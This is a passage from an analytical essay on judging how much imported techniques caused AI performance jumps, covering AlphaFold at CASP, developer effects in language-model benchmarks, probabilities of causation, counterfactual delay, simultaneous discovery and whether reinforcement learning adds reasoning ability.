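The remaining test, whether the entrant wins without the method, is harder to apply. DeepMind entered three systems at CASP13, and Senior, Evans and colleagues report in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that all three used predicted distances. So no contest result shows what the same engineers would have achieved with contacts alone.

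CASP13 offers a partial version of the test, because DeepMind changed its folding method halfway through. For the early proteins, it assembled structures from fragments, as other groups had done for years. It then found that direct minimisation worked well enough by itself. When it later ran the new method on the early proteins too, the results were better than with fragment assembly in every difficulty category. The staff and budget were the same, so the gain came from the method.

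After CASP13 in 2018, DeepMind first tried to build on its existing design, but John Jumper, who led the project, told Scientific American that the team eventually "hit the wall". It then developed AlphaFold 2. The first AlphaFold had the best prediction for about a third of the targets in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 had the best for 88 of 97 in 2020. DeepMind had a modest lead with one method and an overwhelming lead with the other, so its organisation can't have been enough by itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because DeepMind hasn't published how far the old design got before progress stopped, and the team's resources may have grown between 2018 and 2020.

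DeepMind still deserves much of the credit for finding the new method. Outsiders who repeat a result already know that it can work and roughly how, so neither trRosetta nor OpenFold shows that another group would have found DeepMind's designs.

### Developer effects in language models

When many organisations have each built several systems, an analyst can estimate the effect of the organisation statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was the score $y$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. They modelled it as

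$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is the training compute of model $i$. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for every model released in the same period and represents progress that all developers share. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for every model from developer $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains for the individual model. Dividing an effect by $\beta_c$ converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods has a coefficient of 0.692 and $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so its value is

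$$10^{0.692/0.789}\approx 7.5,$$

or 7.5 times the compute. Relative to small developers, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft.

Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among its sources. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% and individual models account for 47%. The other 21% comes from developers and shared progress, mostly developers. In smaller samples restricted to major companies, the developer's share is as high as 34%.

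The balance is different for the best models and for small, efficient ones. The table shows how much each factor changed the log-odds of a correct answer, first between the top models of the earliest and latest periods, then between two small models that both pass 15%:

| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
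| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 scored 30.2%, but GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, which alone more than accounts for the improvement. Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. The advantage of Minitron's developer contributed about as much to this result as shared progress did.

Mertens and colleagues' regression separates a developer's private advantages from shared progress, but it can't show how much of a private advantage comes from organisation and how much from technique. They list fine-tuning methods, good data, larger models used as teachers, and engineering skill as examples of what the developer effect, $\nu_j$, may contain. The gain from an imported technique counts as part of this effect if the company keeps the technique secret, but as shared progress if everyone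 adopts it.

The estimates are also least precise for the companies that attract the most interest. OpenAI's coefficient is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692. This implies a compute factor of about 10, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 550, even if we treat $\beta_c$ as exact. We can't tell from the data whether OpenAI used compute better or worse than a small developer.

Compute figures for many large proprietary models are estimates made by outsiders. When Mertens and colleagues removed 16 models with such figures, compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier, but its contribution fell from about four times that of shared progress to about twice. They also left out ten models trained to reason at length, and report that frontier progress appears less dependent on scale when those models are included. Whitfill's objection that developers with better methods may also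 buy more compute applies here too.

Variation within companies may be the most useful result for judging a single new entrant. After adjustment for developer, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile among the major developers was still 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for another purpose may do badly on MMLU-Pro. Even so, one organisation's systems can differ so much that a single winning entry, like AlphaFold's in 2018, is weak evidence about the organisation behind it.

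### Measuring effort

A developer effect does not show which features of an organisation produced its results. Analysts can measure one of these, effort, directly, but the available measures often disagree.

**Headcount** is the easiest factor to find. AlQuraishi put DeepMind's CASP13 team at about ten researchers, against perhaps a few hundred across dozens of academic groups. DeepMind had outnumbered its rivals in Go, but not here, so a larger workforce can't explain its win. The academic total is misleading, though, because the groups worked separately and mostly kept their methods secret until each contest was over. Xu had good distance predictions and a simple folding step, while Zhang had only contact predictions but a much more sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thought that together they knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold.

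Headcount also leaves out experience and continuity. At DeepMind, professionals worked on the problem together for years with few administrative duties, whereas students and postdoctoral researchers in a university laboratory leave at about the time they have learned the job.

Author lists are public, so analysts can count the people credited on old papers. The 2020 AlphaFold paper has 19 authors and the trRosetta paper has six. But a list may include managers and advisers who spent little time on the work, and it doesn't show who did what. It can still show analysts things they wouldn't learn from a company's name alone. The AlphaFold list shows that the new entrant had brought in one of the field's established experts, David Jones of University College London, who had published his own structure-prediction method in 2001.

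**Experiments** are probably the best measure of DeepMind's ability to test many ideas quickly, which is what AlQuraishi had in mind. DeepMind tried more complicated folding methods before it settled on the simple one. But hardly anyone publishes a count of failed experiments, and the processor-days for the final networks exclude them. trRosetta's 45 processor-days also exclude them, along with whatever its developers saved by learning from DeepMind.

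**Money** spent covers both staff and computers in a single figure, but companies rarely publish it by project. A large budget also makes little difference unless the company spends it on the problem. AlQuraishi pointed out that pharmaceutical companies had ample funds and far more reason than Google's parent company to care about protein structures, yet had invested almost nothing in predicting them.

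### When effort is part of how a technique works

Even with a perfect measure of effort, an analyst would still have to decide whether to subtract it. The trend adjustment for Go treated effort as a competing explanation to the technique, which makes sense if the extra people would have joined the field anyway. But people often join a field because a new technique has made progress possible there, and their work is then one of the ways the technique improves results.

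Suppose a technique adds $a$ points with the existing staff and also attracts $c$ engineers, each of whom adds $b$ points. Its total effect is

$$a+bc.$$

If $a$ is 4, $b$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 10, the total is 10 points. An analyst who holds effort fixed will credit the technique with 4. That is right for a laboratory that can't hire anyone, but a field that expects a similar influx of engineers should expect all 10. If the engineers had come for another reason, such as publicity for their company, only 4 points would be due to the technique in either case.

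DeepMind probably entered protein prediction partly because of the imported technique and partly for other reasons. The field had abundant data, a clear score and a public contest, which attract a company that likes well-defined problems and wide attention. AlQuraishi noted in 2020 that the subject had also become almost entirely a machine-learning problem by the late 2010s, and machine learning is DeepMind's speciality. Xu's residual networks had helped to turn it into a problem that DeepMind's engineers were equipped to solve. Some of the credit for their work therefore belongs to that earlier import, and subtracting all of DeepMind's contribution would understate what the technique did for the field.

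An organisation's resources can also help it find the technique. AlQuraishi thought that DeepMind would probably not have found its simple folding method without the capacity to try so many alternatives. Yang and colleagues could then use similar ideas with much less effort than the discovery had taken. A field importing a finished method, as trRosetta's developers did, should therefore look mainly at the effort needed to use it, but one that still has to adapt the method may need a search closer to DeepMind's.

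## Estimating what would have happened without the technique

An analyst who looks back at a performance jump wants to know whether it would have happened without the technique. This is a question about the *causes of effects*, whereas a laboratory that wants to know what will happen if it adopts a technique is asking about the *effects of causes*. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) quotes his warning that it is generally much easier to study what a cause will do than to find out what caused a given result.

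Both questions run into what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same case both with and without the cause. Experimenters get round it by comparing averages over many cases. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, show why those averages are usually enough to decide whether to use a treatment but not to explain a particular outcome. In their invented trial, 30% of people with a headache recover if they take aspirin and 12% if they don't. Someone with a headache can use those figures to decide whether to take aspirin, but not to find out afterwards whether it caused their recovery, because the trial doesn't show which people would have recovered without it. Similarly, a matched comparison can show that a technique is worth adopting without showing whether a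 past jump depended on it.

### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned the analyst's question into a number. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an event would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did in fact occur:

$$PN=P(Y_{x'}=\text{false}\mid X=\text{true},\ Y=\text{true}).$$

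For an imported technique, $X$ is adoption, $Y$ is the jump in performance, and $Y_{x'}$ is how the same field would have performed if it had not adopted the technique.

Imagine that ten fields adopt a technique and six of them jump, while two of ten comparable fields jump without it. If adoption was as good as random, both groups should contain about the same mix of fields. The mix could be either of these, or anything in between:

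| What the field would do | Fields in ten, if the technique never prevents a jump | Fields in ten, at the other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Jump with or without the technique | 2 | 0 |
| Jump only with it | 4 | 6 |
| Jump only without it | 0 | 2 |
| Not jump either way | 4 | 2 |

In both columns, six fields in ten jump with the technique and two in ten jump without it. But in the left-hand column only four of the six jumps needed the technique, and in the right-hand column all six did. The general formula gives the same range:

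$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{0.2}{0.6}\right)\le PN\le \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.8}{0.6}\right),$$

so the chance that a given adopter's jump needed the technique lies between two thirds and one. A larger experiment would not narrow it, because it would still record only the totals.

The answer is exactly two thirds if the technique never prevents a jump. That assumption could be wrong, because a fashionable import could draw people away from an older method that was about to succeed. Dawid and colleagues point out that data can't confirm the assumption, since it concerns what would have happened in the same case both with and without the technique.

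### Why few real cases meet the conditions

Ten fields in each group is a small sample. If eight of the twenty would have jumped with or without the technique, random assignment would still put six or more of them among the adopters about 8% of the time. Adoption also isn't random. Researchers import a technique where they expect it to work, often because the field already has plenty of data or has just received more compute.

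Tian and Pearl show how badly this can mislead with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it. If the drug never saves anyone, those figures alone suggest a probability of necessity of 0.125, meaning that only one in eight of the users who died would have survived without the drug. But among 1,000 patients who chose the drug, 2 died, and among 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. The experiment implies that about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug, and the deaths among those who avoided it already account for all 28. So both of the users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

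An analyst of imported techniques has only data like those from the patients who chose their own treatment. It may help to compare a field with others like it. In another example from Dawid and colleagues, a treatment doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.5. But the patients fall into two equally large groups. In one, the treatment raises recovery from 12% to 60%, so the probability is at least 0.8. In the other, it lowers recovery from 24% to 12%, and the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Fields with abundant data and fields with little might differ in the same way, but dividing twenty fields into groups leaves very few in each.

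The fields also influence one another, as when chess programmers built on research in Go, so a field that didn't adopt the technique may still have benefited from it. Calling a change in a score a "jump" also reduces it to a yes-or-no outcome. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends probabilities of causation to scores and concludes that they generally can't be calculated exactly. The range of possible values narrows if the analyst assumes that cases that do well with the technique also tend to do well without it.

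### Pre-emption and joint necessity

Even an exact probability of necessity can be misleading in cases of *pre-emption*, where the imported technique produces a jump just before a second method would have reached the same score. The technique caused the jump but wasn't necessary, because the jump would have happened anyway. Machine geometry may be a mild case, since a system with no neural network passed AlphaGeometry's score about a year later. But that system's developers had AlphaGeometry's published work to learn from, so it isn't clear that they would have been so close without it.

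*Joint necessity* causes the opposite problem. Take the field from the earlier example, which scores 40 with the old method on old compute, 45 with only the new method, 50 with only the new compute, and 80 with both. If a jump means reaching 60, removing either the method or the compute prevents it. Each therefore has a probability of necessity of 1, so each "caused" the whole jump. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because, unlike Shapley values, they don't divide the jump into shares. Dawid and colleagues give the example of a smoker who lives beside a busy road and develops lung cancer. Smoking and air pollution can both be causes of the cancer, so their probabilities can also add up to more than 1.

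They also depend on the threshold the analyst chooses for a jump. If a jump meant reaching only 48 in the same field, the new method would not have been necessary, because new compute alone would have been enough.

When two causes are both necessary, people still tend to single out one. A fire needs a match and oxygen, but we normally blame the match. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses this example to distinguish causes from enablers by their *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that adding a factor would produce the effect in a case where both were absent. Striking a match often starts a fire because oxygen is nearly always there, whereas adding oxygen rarely does because there is seldom a lit match. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the convolutional network looks more like the match, since every team already had the photographs and could buy the graphics processors. Cheaper chips would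 be the match in a field where everyone already knew the technique and was waiting for chips to become affordable.

There is also a case for leaving necessity out of explanations. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) considers an event that needs two factors, one rare and the other far rarer. Removing the less rare factor would have prevented the event where it occurred, but would make no difference in almost all other cases, because the rarer factor would be missing. The paper therefore explains events only by the effects of intervening across many cases, which other people can test. That seems right for a field deciding what to import, because a technique may have been necessary for a famous jump and still do little for most adopters if the jump also needed something as rare as an exceptional team.

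### Choosing the alternative

Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some other cause. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, Ann takes two aspirins, but otherwise she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. "Without the technique" is just as vague, and the answer for AlphaFold 2 depends on which alternative the analyst specifies.

If nobody had invented attention, the operation that AlphaFold 2 took from language processing, language researchers would have lacked it too. Much of the software, money and talent in machine learning would then have gone elsewhere, and nobody can say with any confidence what protein prediction would look like as a result.

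A smaller change is to suppose that attention existed but DeepMind had not brought it to proteins. At about the same time as DeepMind's work, and apparently independently, a team at Facebook built the MSA Transformer, which applies attention to alignments of related proteins. Somebody else would therefore have imported attention almost at once, though not necessarily with anything like AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

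Alternatively, DeepMind could have kept the same staff and budget but used another method. The best evidence of how that would have gone is that the team had got stuck with its first design. AlQuraishi adds in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that even a different group within DeepMind would probably have had a different result. So attention can look indispensable to this team and also easy for the field to get from someone else.

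The analyst must also decide what else would have changed without the technique. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe lawsuits in which American states claimed health costs from tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, which might have cost the states more. To calculate the damages the states had in mind, one has to imagine people who lived just as long but in better health. Dawid and Musio think no such choice is right in every context. An analyst who imagines AI development without a technique faces a similar choice about whether to keep the engineers and compute it attracted, and should state which option they chose.

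### Measuring the delay

Death creates a special difficulty for the ordinary test of causation, because everyone dies eventually, whatever they were exposed to. Dawid and Musio mention the obvious alternative, which is to ask whether death would have come later. The same approach suits scientific results, since someone would probably have reached most of them in the end. The *counterfactual delay* is

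$$\text{delay}=T_{\text{without}}-T_{\text{actual}},$$

where each $T$ is the date on which the field first reaches a stated level of performance.

Measuring credit by delay handles both of the awkward cases. If a rival method was six months behind, the technique gets credit for six months instead of for everything or nothing. If the technique and the compute were both necessary, their delays can still differ. For example, the field might have got the compute two years later, but the technique only six years later. A funder would learn more from those two delays than from being told that each factor was necessary with probability 1.

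Analysts can estimate how much later a result would have come without the technique by counting how many years ahead of trend it was, but this assumes the old trend would have continued. DeepMind's Go programs were about nine years ahead of trend, but other groups were already using neural networks, so the delay without DeepMind would probably have been shorter than that.

How long an advance would have taken without the technique depends heavily on how many other groups were trying. If one laboratory has a 10% chance of success each year, the expected wait is ten years. With five laboratories working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, and the expected wait falls to about two and a half years. Two experts who agree about each laboratory's prospects could therefore give very different estimates for the field if they assume different numbers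 of laboratories.

### How far academia lagged behind AlphaFold 2

Mohammed AlQuraishi's estimates of how long academic groups would have needed to match AlphaFold 2 are unusually informative because we know how they changed. Soon after CASP14, in late 2020, AlQuraishi told a friend that it would probably have taken them ten years. The friend thought two years was more likely. AlQuraishi then conceded that ten might have been too harsh, but gave no revised figure. In July 2021, after reading the full description of the system, AlQuraishi wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that it would have taken at least five or six years.

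Disagreement from an informed colleague is a fair reason to be less sure, but the friend offered only an opinion, while the paper contained new facts. AlQuraishi had expected DeepMind to use its enormous computing resources to get past problems that other groups would have to solve through ingenuity. The paper instead described many new ideas and very efficient software. This matters for the delay because falling compute prices would have eroded a lead that came mainly from compute, without any help from biologists. Academic groups would have had to come up with the ideas themselves, and AlQuraishi thought they would find professional software engineering even harder to match.

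The estimate is more likely to be too long than too short. It covers only universities, and the MSA Transformer shows that at least one other company was working on part of the problem. Another group also wouldn't have needed every one of DeepMind's ideas. In the ablations, removing invariant point attention hardly reduced accuracy as long as recycling remained, so a simpler system might have come close. But AlQuraishi said "at least", and few outsiders knew the system better, since he had reviewed the paper before publication.

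AlQuraishi's older forecasts offer a partial check. In a 2018 blog post, AlQuraishi predicted a median GDT between 70 and 90 by 2022. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020. After seeing that result, AlQuraishi recalled having expected scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s, which would make AlphaFold 2 roughly eight years early, but surprise could have distorted that memory. Both forecasts also came after DeepMind's first win, so they were forecasts for a field that already included DeepMind.

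The time academic groups took to follow DeepMind does not show how long a good laboratory would have taken to get there first. David Baker's laboratory released RoseTTAFold, a system with some similar ideas, in mid-2021, only about half a year after DeepMind presented its results. But by then other groups had heard DeepMind outline the method.

AlQuraishi suggests looking instead at how far Baker's laboratory progressed between CASP13 and CASP14, before anyone outside DeepMind had seen AlphaFold 2. Even that comparison overstates academia's independent progress, because much of the improvement came from copying the first AlphaFold. After December 2018, no group of leading academic laboratories was free of DeepMind's influence, so later results cannot show what they would have achieved without it.

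### How often someone else was close

Research on simultaneous discovery gives some idea of how replaceable discoverers usually are. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that such results depend more on the state of knowledge than on individual genius.

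Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Merton argued that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had several if the others had not stopped work when they heard the news. With Elinor Barber, Merton had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. These counts allow a rough estimate of how common multiple discovery is. If the number of groups that independently reach a discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the ratio of triples to doubles is $\mu/3$, so

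$$\mu=3\times\frac{51}{179}\approx 0.85.$$

With that mean, about 37% of discoveries would have more than one discoverer.

Errors in the list of discoveries carry over into that figure. Historians are more likely to notice a discovery that three people made than one that two people made, which makes $\mu$ too high. Rivals who gave up leave no record, which makes $\mu$ too low. Lists may also count two results as the same discovery when they differ in ways that matter. For example, the MSA Transformer and AlphaFold 2 share an important idea, but only AlphaFold 2 predicts structures to near-experimental accuracy.

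The management researcher Michaël Bikard relies less on famous cases by searching the scientific literature for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side for the same finding. This turns up many obscure discoveries, but it still misses groups that abandoned their work, because both groups must have published.

AlQuraishi's laboratory was one such group. It had spent two years working on refining protein structures directly in three dimensions when DeepMind revealed that AlphaFold 2 did something similar. AlQuraishi described this as being scooped, and observed that once anyone has solved a problem, it becomes hard to publish a different solution. We know how close his laboratory's work was only because he wrote about it.

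Even when someone else would have made the same discovery, the delay can be long. Gregor Mendel presented the laws of heredity in 1865, and other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Simultaneous discovery is a good reason to doubt that nobody else could have found a technique, but an analyst still needs evidence from the particular case to estimate how many years later someone else would have found it.

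### Tracing a single case

*Process tracing* means reconstructing one case step by step and checking the record against what each explanation implies. To estimate how much later another group would have reached the same result, the analyst lists the steps it would have needed, finds out which ones outsiders had already taken, and estimates the time for the rest. Dated papers, drafts, code and contest entries are better evidence than later recollections, because people produced them before they knew the outcome.

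Several parts of AlphaFold 2 were within reach of other groups. By 2019, AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each built, within months of each other, a system that could be trained as a whole, from sequence to structure. Xu's group had reached distance prediction independently of DeepMind. AlQuraishi's laboratory was also working on refinement in three dimensions, but the amount of computation slowed it down. This work suggests that other groups would have found many of the components within a few years. It is much weaker evidence of who would have combined them, and neither of the two complete systems was competitive with the leading methods when it came out.

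Analysts can also use dates to correct a plausible story. At CASP14, DeepMind called part of its system an "SE(3)-equivariant transformer", the name of a method other researchers had recently published. Many people, including AlQuraishi, guessed that the two were closely related. AlQuraishi later decided that this had little merit, because the groups had worked at about the same time and DeepMind's published design looked more like an earlier one by Ingraham and colleagues. Some people also thought DeepMind had released its code in response to RoseTTAFold. AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's paper, reports that DeepMind had planned the release well before RoseTTAFold appeared.

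*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) uses a chain of three events to show that even a complete record has limits. In the AI case, a team adopts a technique, makes an intermediate advance, and then achieves a jump in performance. Suppose teams make the advance 60% of the time with the technique and 30% without it, and achieve the jump 80% of the time with the advance and 20% without it. The analyst has documents showing that all three events occurred.

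The advance might have happened without the technique with a probability of up to $0.3/0.6=0.5$. If it hadn't, the jump might still have happened with a probability of up to $0.2/0.8=0.25$. The chance of a jump without the technique could therefore be as high as

$$0.5+0.5\times0.25=0.625,$$

or as low as zero, and the probability of necessity lies between 0.375 and 1. Without any record of the intermediate advance, the lower limit would have been 0.32, so documenting it hardly helped. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) reached a similar conclusion about longer chains. Even when the analyst knows how likely each step is to lead to the next, confirming that the steps took place adds only modestly to the case for causation.

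Finding that a step did not happen can be far more informative than finding that it did. If a cause can affect the outcome only through one step, never prevents that step, and the step did not happen, the cause was not necessary for the outcome. For example, the cutoff date of AlphaFold 2's training data is enough to rule out any gain from training on newer structures.

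## Judging a jump when the developer has not published the experiments

Process tracing needs a detailed record, and companies that sell language models seldom publish one. They rarely say how large a model is, what text it learned from, or how much worse it performed when they left something out. To judge what an imported technique contributed, outsiders have only the products, their prices, the company's statements, and experiments on open models that anyone can train.

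Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make a system more likely to repeat what succeeded, is a good test case. DeepMind had used it to play Atari games and to train AlphaGo Zero. Developers then applied it to language models, using problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass set tests. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out its working at length before it answers. It scored far higher in mathematics and science than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. But o1 also used much more run-time compute, and only OpenAI knows what else had changed.

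### What outsiders can observe

Release dates are only a rough guide to which model was built on which. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg treat o1 as GPT-4o with reasoning training added, but they acknowledge that the later o3 could have been built on GPT-4.1. DeepSeek released its ordinary model V3 before its reasoning model R1, but V3 had already learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1, so comparing the two would understate what reasoning training adds. A later model also doesn't always use more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists an estimate that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

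Prices give a rough idea of run-time compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. The higher price could reflect a larger network or just a larger profit margin. Speed is no better a guide, because a quick reply may come from a small network, newer chips, or a server with few users.

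Developers' statements are most useful when they are specific. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its "extended thinking" switched off, as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this is the main reason for treating the two as a matched pair. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 shows how much can hang on what a company leaves out. It has two panels, one for more reinforcement learning and one for more thinking time, and neither has numbers on its compute axis. The philosopher Toby Ord read the slopes off the chart. A hundred times more thinking took the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more training took it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that training would need about 10,000 times more compute to produce the first of those gains. That figure rounds the second slope to half the first. Without the rounding it is

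$$100^{60/33}\approx 4{,}000,$$

so a small reading error more than doubles the answer. Epoch AI objects that the chart has few points and that a better training algorithm can double the slope.

Many reasoning models let users set how long the model runs before answering, so outsiders can get better evidence by testing a product at several settings. Open reproductions are the other good source, because researchers can change one thing at a time. They show what a technique can do in a model of known origin, though the developer may have used it quite differently.

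### An estimate of ten times the compute

Ho and Berg expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. They asked how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, to match o1. They took OpenAI's earlier models and fitted an S-shaped curve $s(C)$ that gives the benchmark score for each amount of pre-training compute $C$. They then found the point on the curve where an ordinary model would reach the reasoning model's score, and divided:

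$$\text{gain}=\frac{s^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{C_{\text{ordinary model}}}.$$

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored about as well as GPT-4o would be expected to with an estimated nine times the training compute. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning model in each pair had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the other model, so extra training compute can't explain a gain of that size.

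The range is wide because the curves rest on few models and the top of an S-curve is nearly flat, so one or two points of score can correspond to a large difference in compute. The larger models on the curve also tended to be newer and to have better methods, which makes the effect of compute look too large and the gain from reasoning too small. But the calculation also counts any unannounced improvement between the two models in a pair as part of the gain from reasoning, which makes that gain look too large.

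The gain also depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget gained four times as much on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest, as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. For example, reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks also favour questions with checkable answers, which are what the training rewards, so the figure of ten is probably too high for ordinary work.

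Ho and Berg say the gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's on these benchmarks. That is consistent with the older regression estimate of 7.2 for the transformer, but not with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's gain keeps growing with compute.

### Training or longer thinking?

The factor of ten reflects both reinforcement learning and longer thinking on each question. Analysts can partly separate the two with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its extended thinking off. Ho and Berg found that the model without extended thinking already had about half the total gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a logarithmic scale, and they credited training and thinking roughly equally.

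But switching extended thinking off doesn't make the answers equally long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of what looked like training was more run-time compute. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), corrected for this with the same data. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths, read off what it would score at the older model's length, and counted only the remaining gap as the effect of training:

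| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92 |

Ord's matching is an improvement, and it seems to show that training added little at a fixed length. Crediting all the rest to run-time compute is more doubtful, because before the training the model may not have been able to use a chain of working 30 times as long. If so, most of the second column is an interaction between training and run-time compute.

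The crossed design for these two causes has four cells, and Ord's data fill three of them. The missing one is the older model made to think for 30 times as long. Suppose this would have gained $x$ points on the MATH questions. Training adds 6 points if it comes first and $34-x$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

$$\frac{6+(34-x)}{2}=20-\frac{x}{2}.$$

If the older model would have gained nothing from longer thinking, training accounts for 20 of the 34 points, or 59%. If it would have gained the full 28, training accounts for 6 points, or 18%. The same calculation puts training's share at 37% to 69% for GPQA Diamond and 8% to 54% for the mock AIME. Ord's shares for training are the low ends of these ranges, so they are right only if the older model could have used the extra time just as well.

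Epoch AI accepts that much of the gain comes through longer output, but notes that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks they could not do before, however long they thought. Later models also reason more briefly. Anthropic, for example, substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The division in the table is for one pair of early models and could be quite different for later ones.

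### Whether the training teaches anything new

Experiments on open models can show more directly what reinforcement learning adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after the training, letting each try every problem up to 1,024 times. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try has

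$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try has a $p=0.003$ chance of success, a single try almost always fails, but at least one of 256 tries succeeds 54% of the time. A technique that only makes existing solutions more likely will therefore raise pass@1 but barely change pass@256, while a technique that teaches new skills should raise both.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, and the untrained *base models* caught up and overtook them as the number of tries grew. The percentages for one 7-billion-parameter model, on test problems from a set called Omni-MATH and on the easier MATH-500, show the pattern:

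| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training *sharpens* the base model, making it more likely to find solutions already within its reach. They also checked whether the base model was just guessing. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics, it had reasoned correctly at least once.

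This result is surprising because reinforcement learning had worked so well in games. Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and could improve without an obvious limit, whereas a language model starts with patterns it learned in pre-training. There are also vastly more possible sentences than Go moves, so a model that moves far from those patterns usually produces nonsense and gets no reward. Success in games was therefore poor evidence of how reinforcement learning would work in language models.

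Later experiments have weakened the conclusion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that trainers typically sample only eight answers to each problem. If even one is right, the model would almost certainly succeed within 256 tries, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and may lower it by making the answers less varied. The researchers also tracked individual problems and found some that the trained model could solve but the base model had failed 256 times. The trained model failed a larger number that the base model had solved, and these losses hid the gains in the average.

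They then designed a method that trains mostly on problems the model has not yet solved. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while standard training lowered it to 46.7%. The gain is only three problems out of 30, and on two larger sets the method did no better than the base model. The evidence is convincing that training can add abilities, but not that it adds many, at least in small models.

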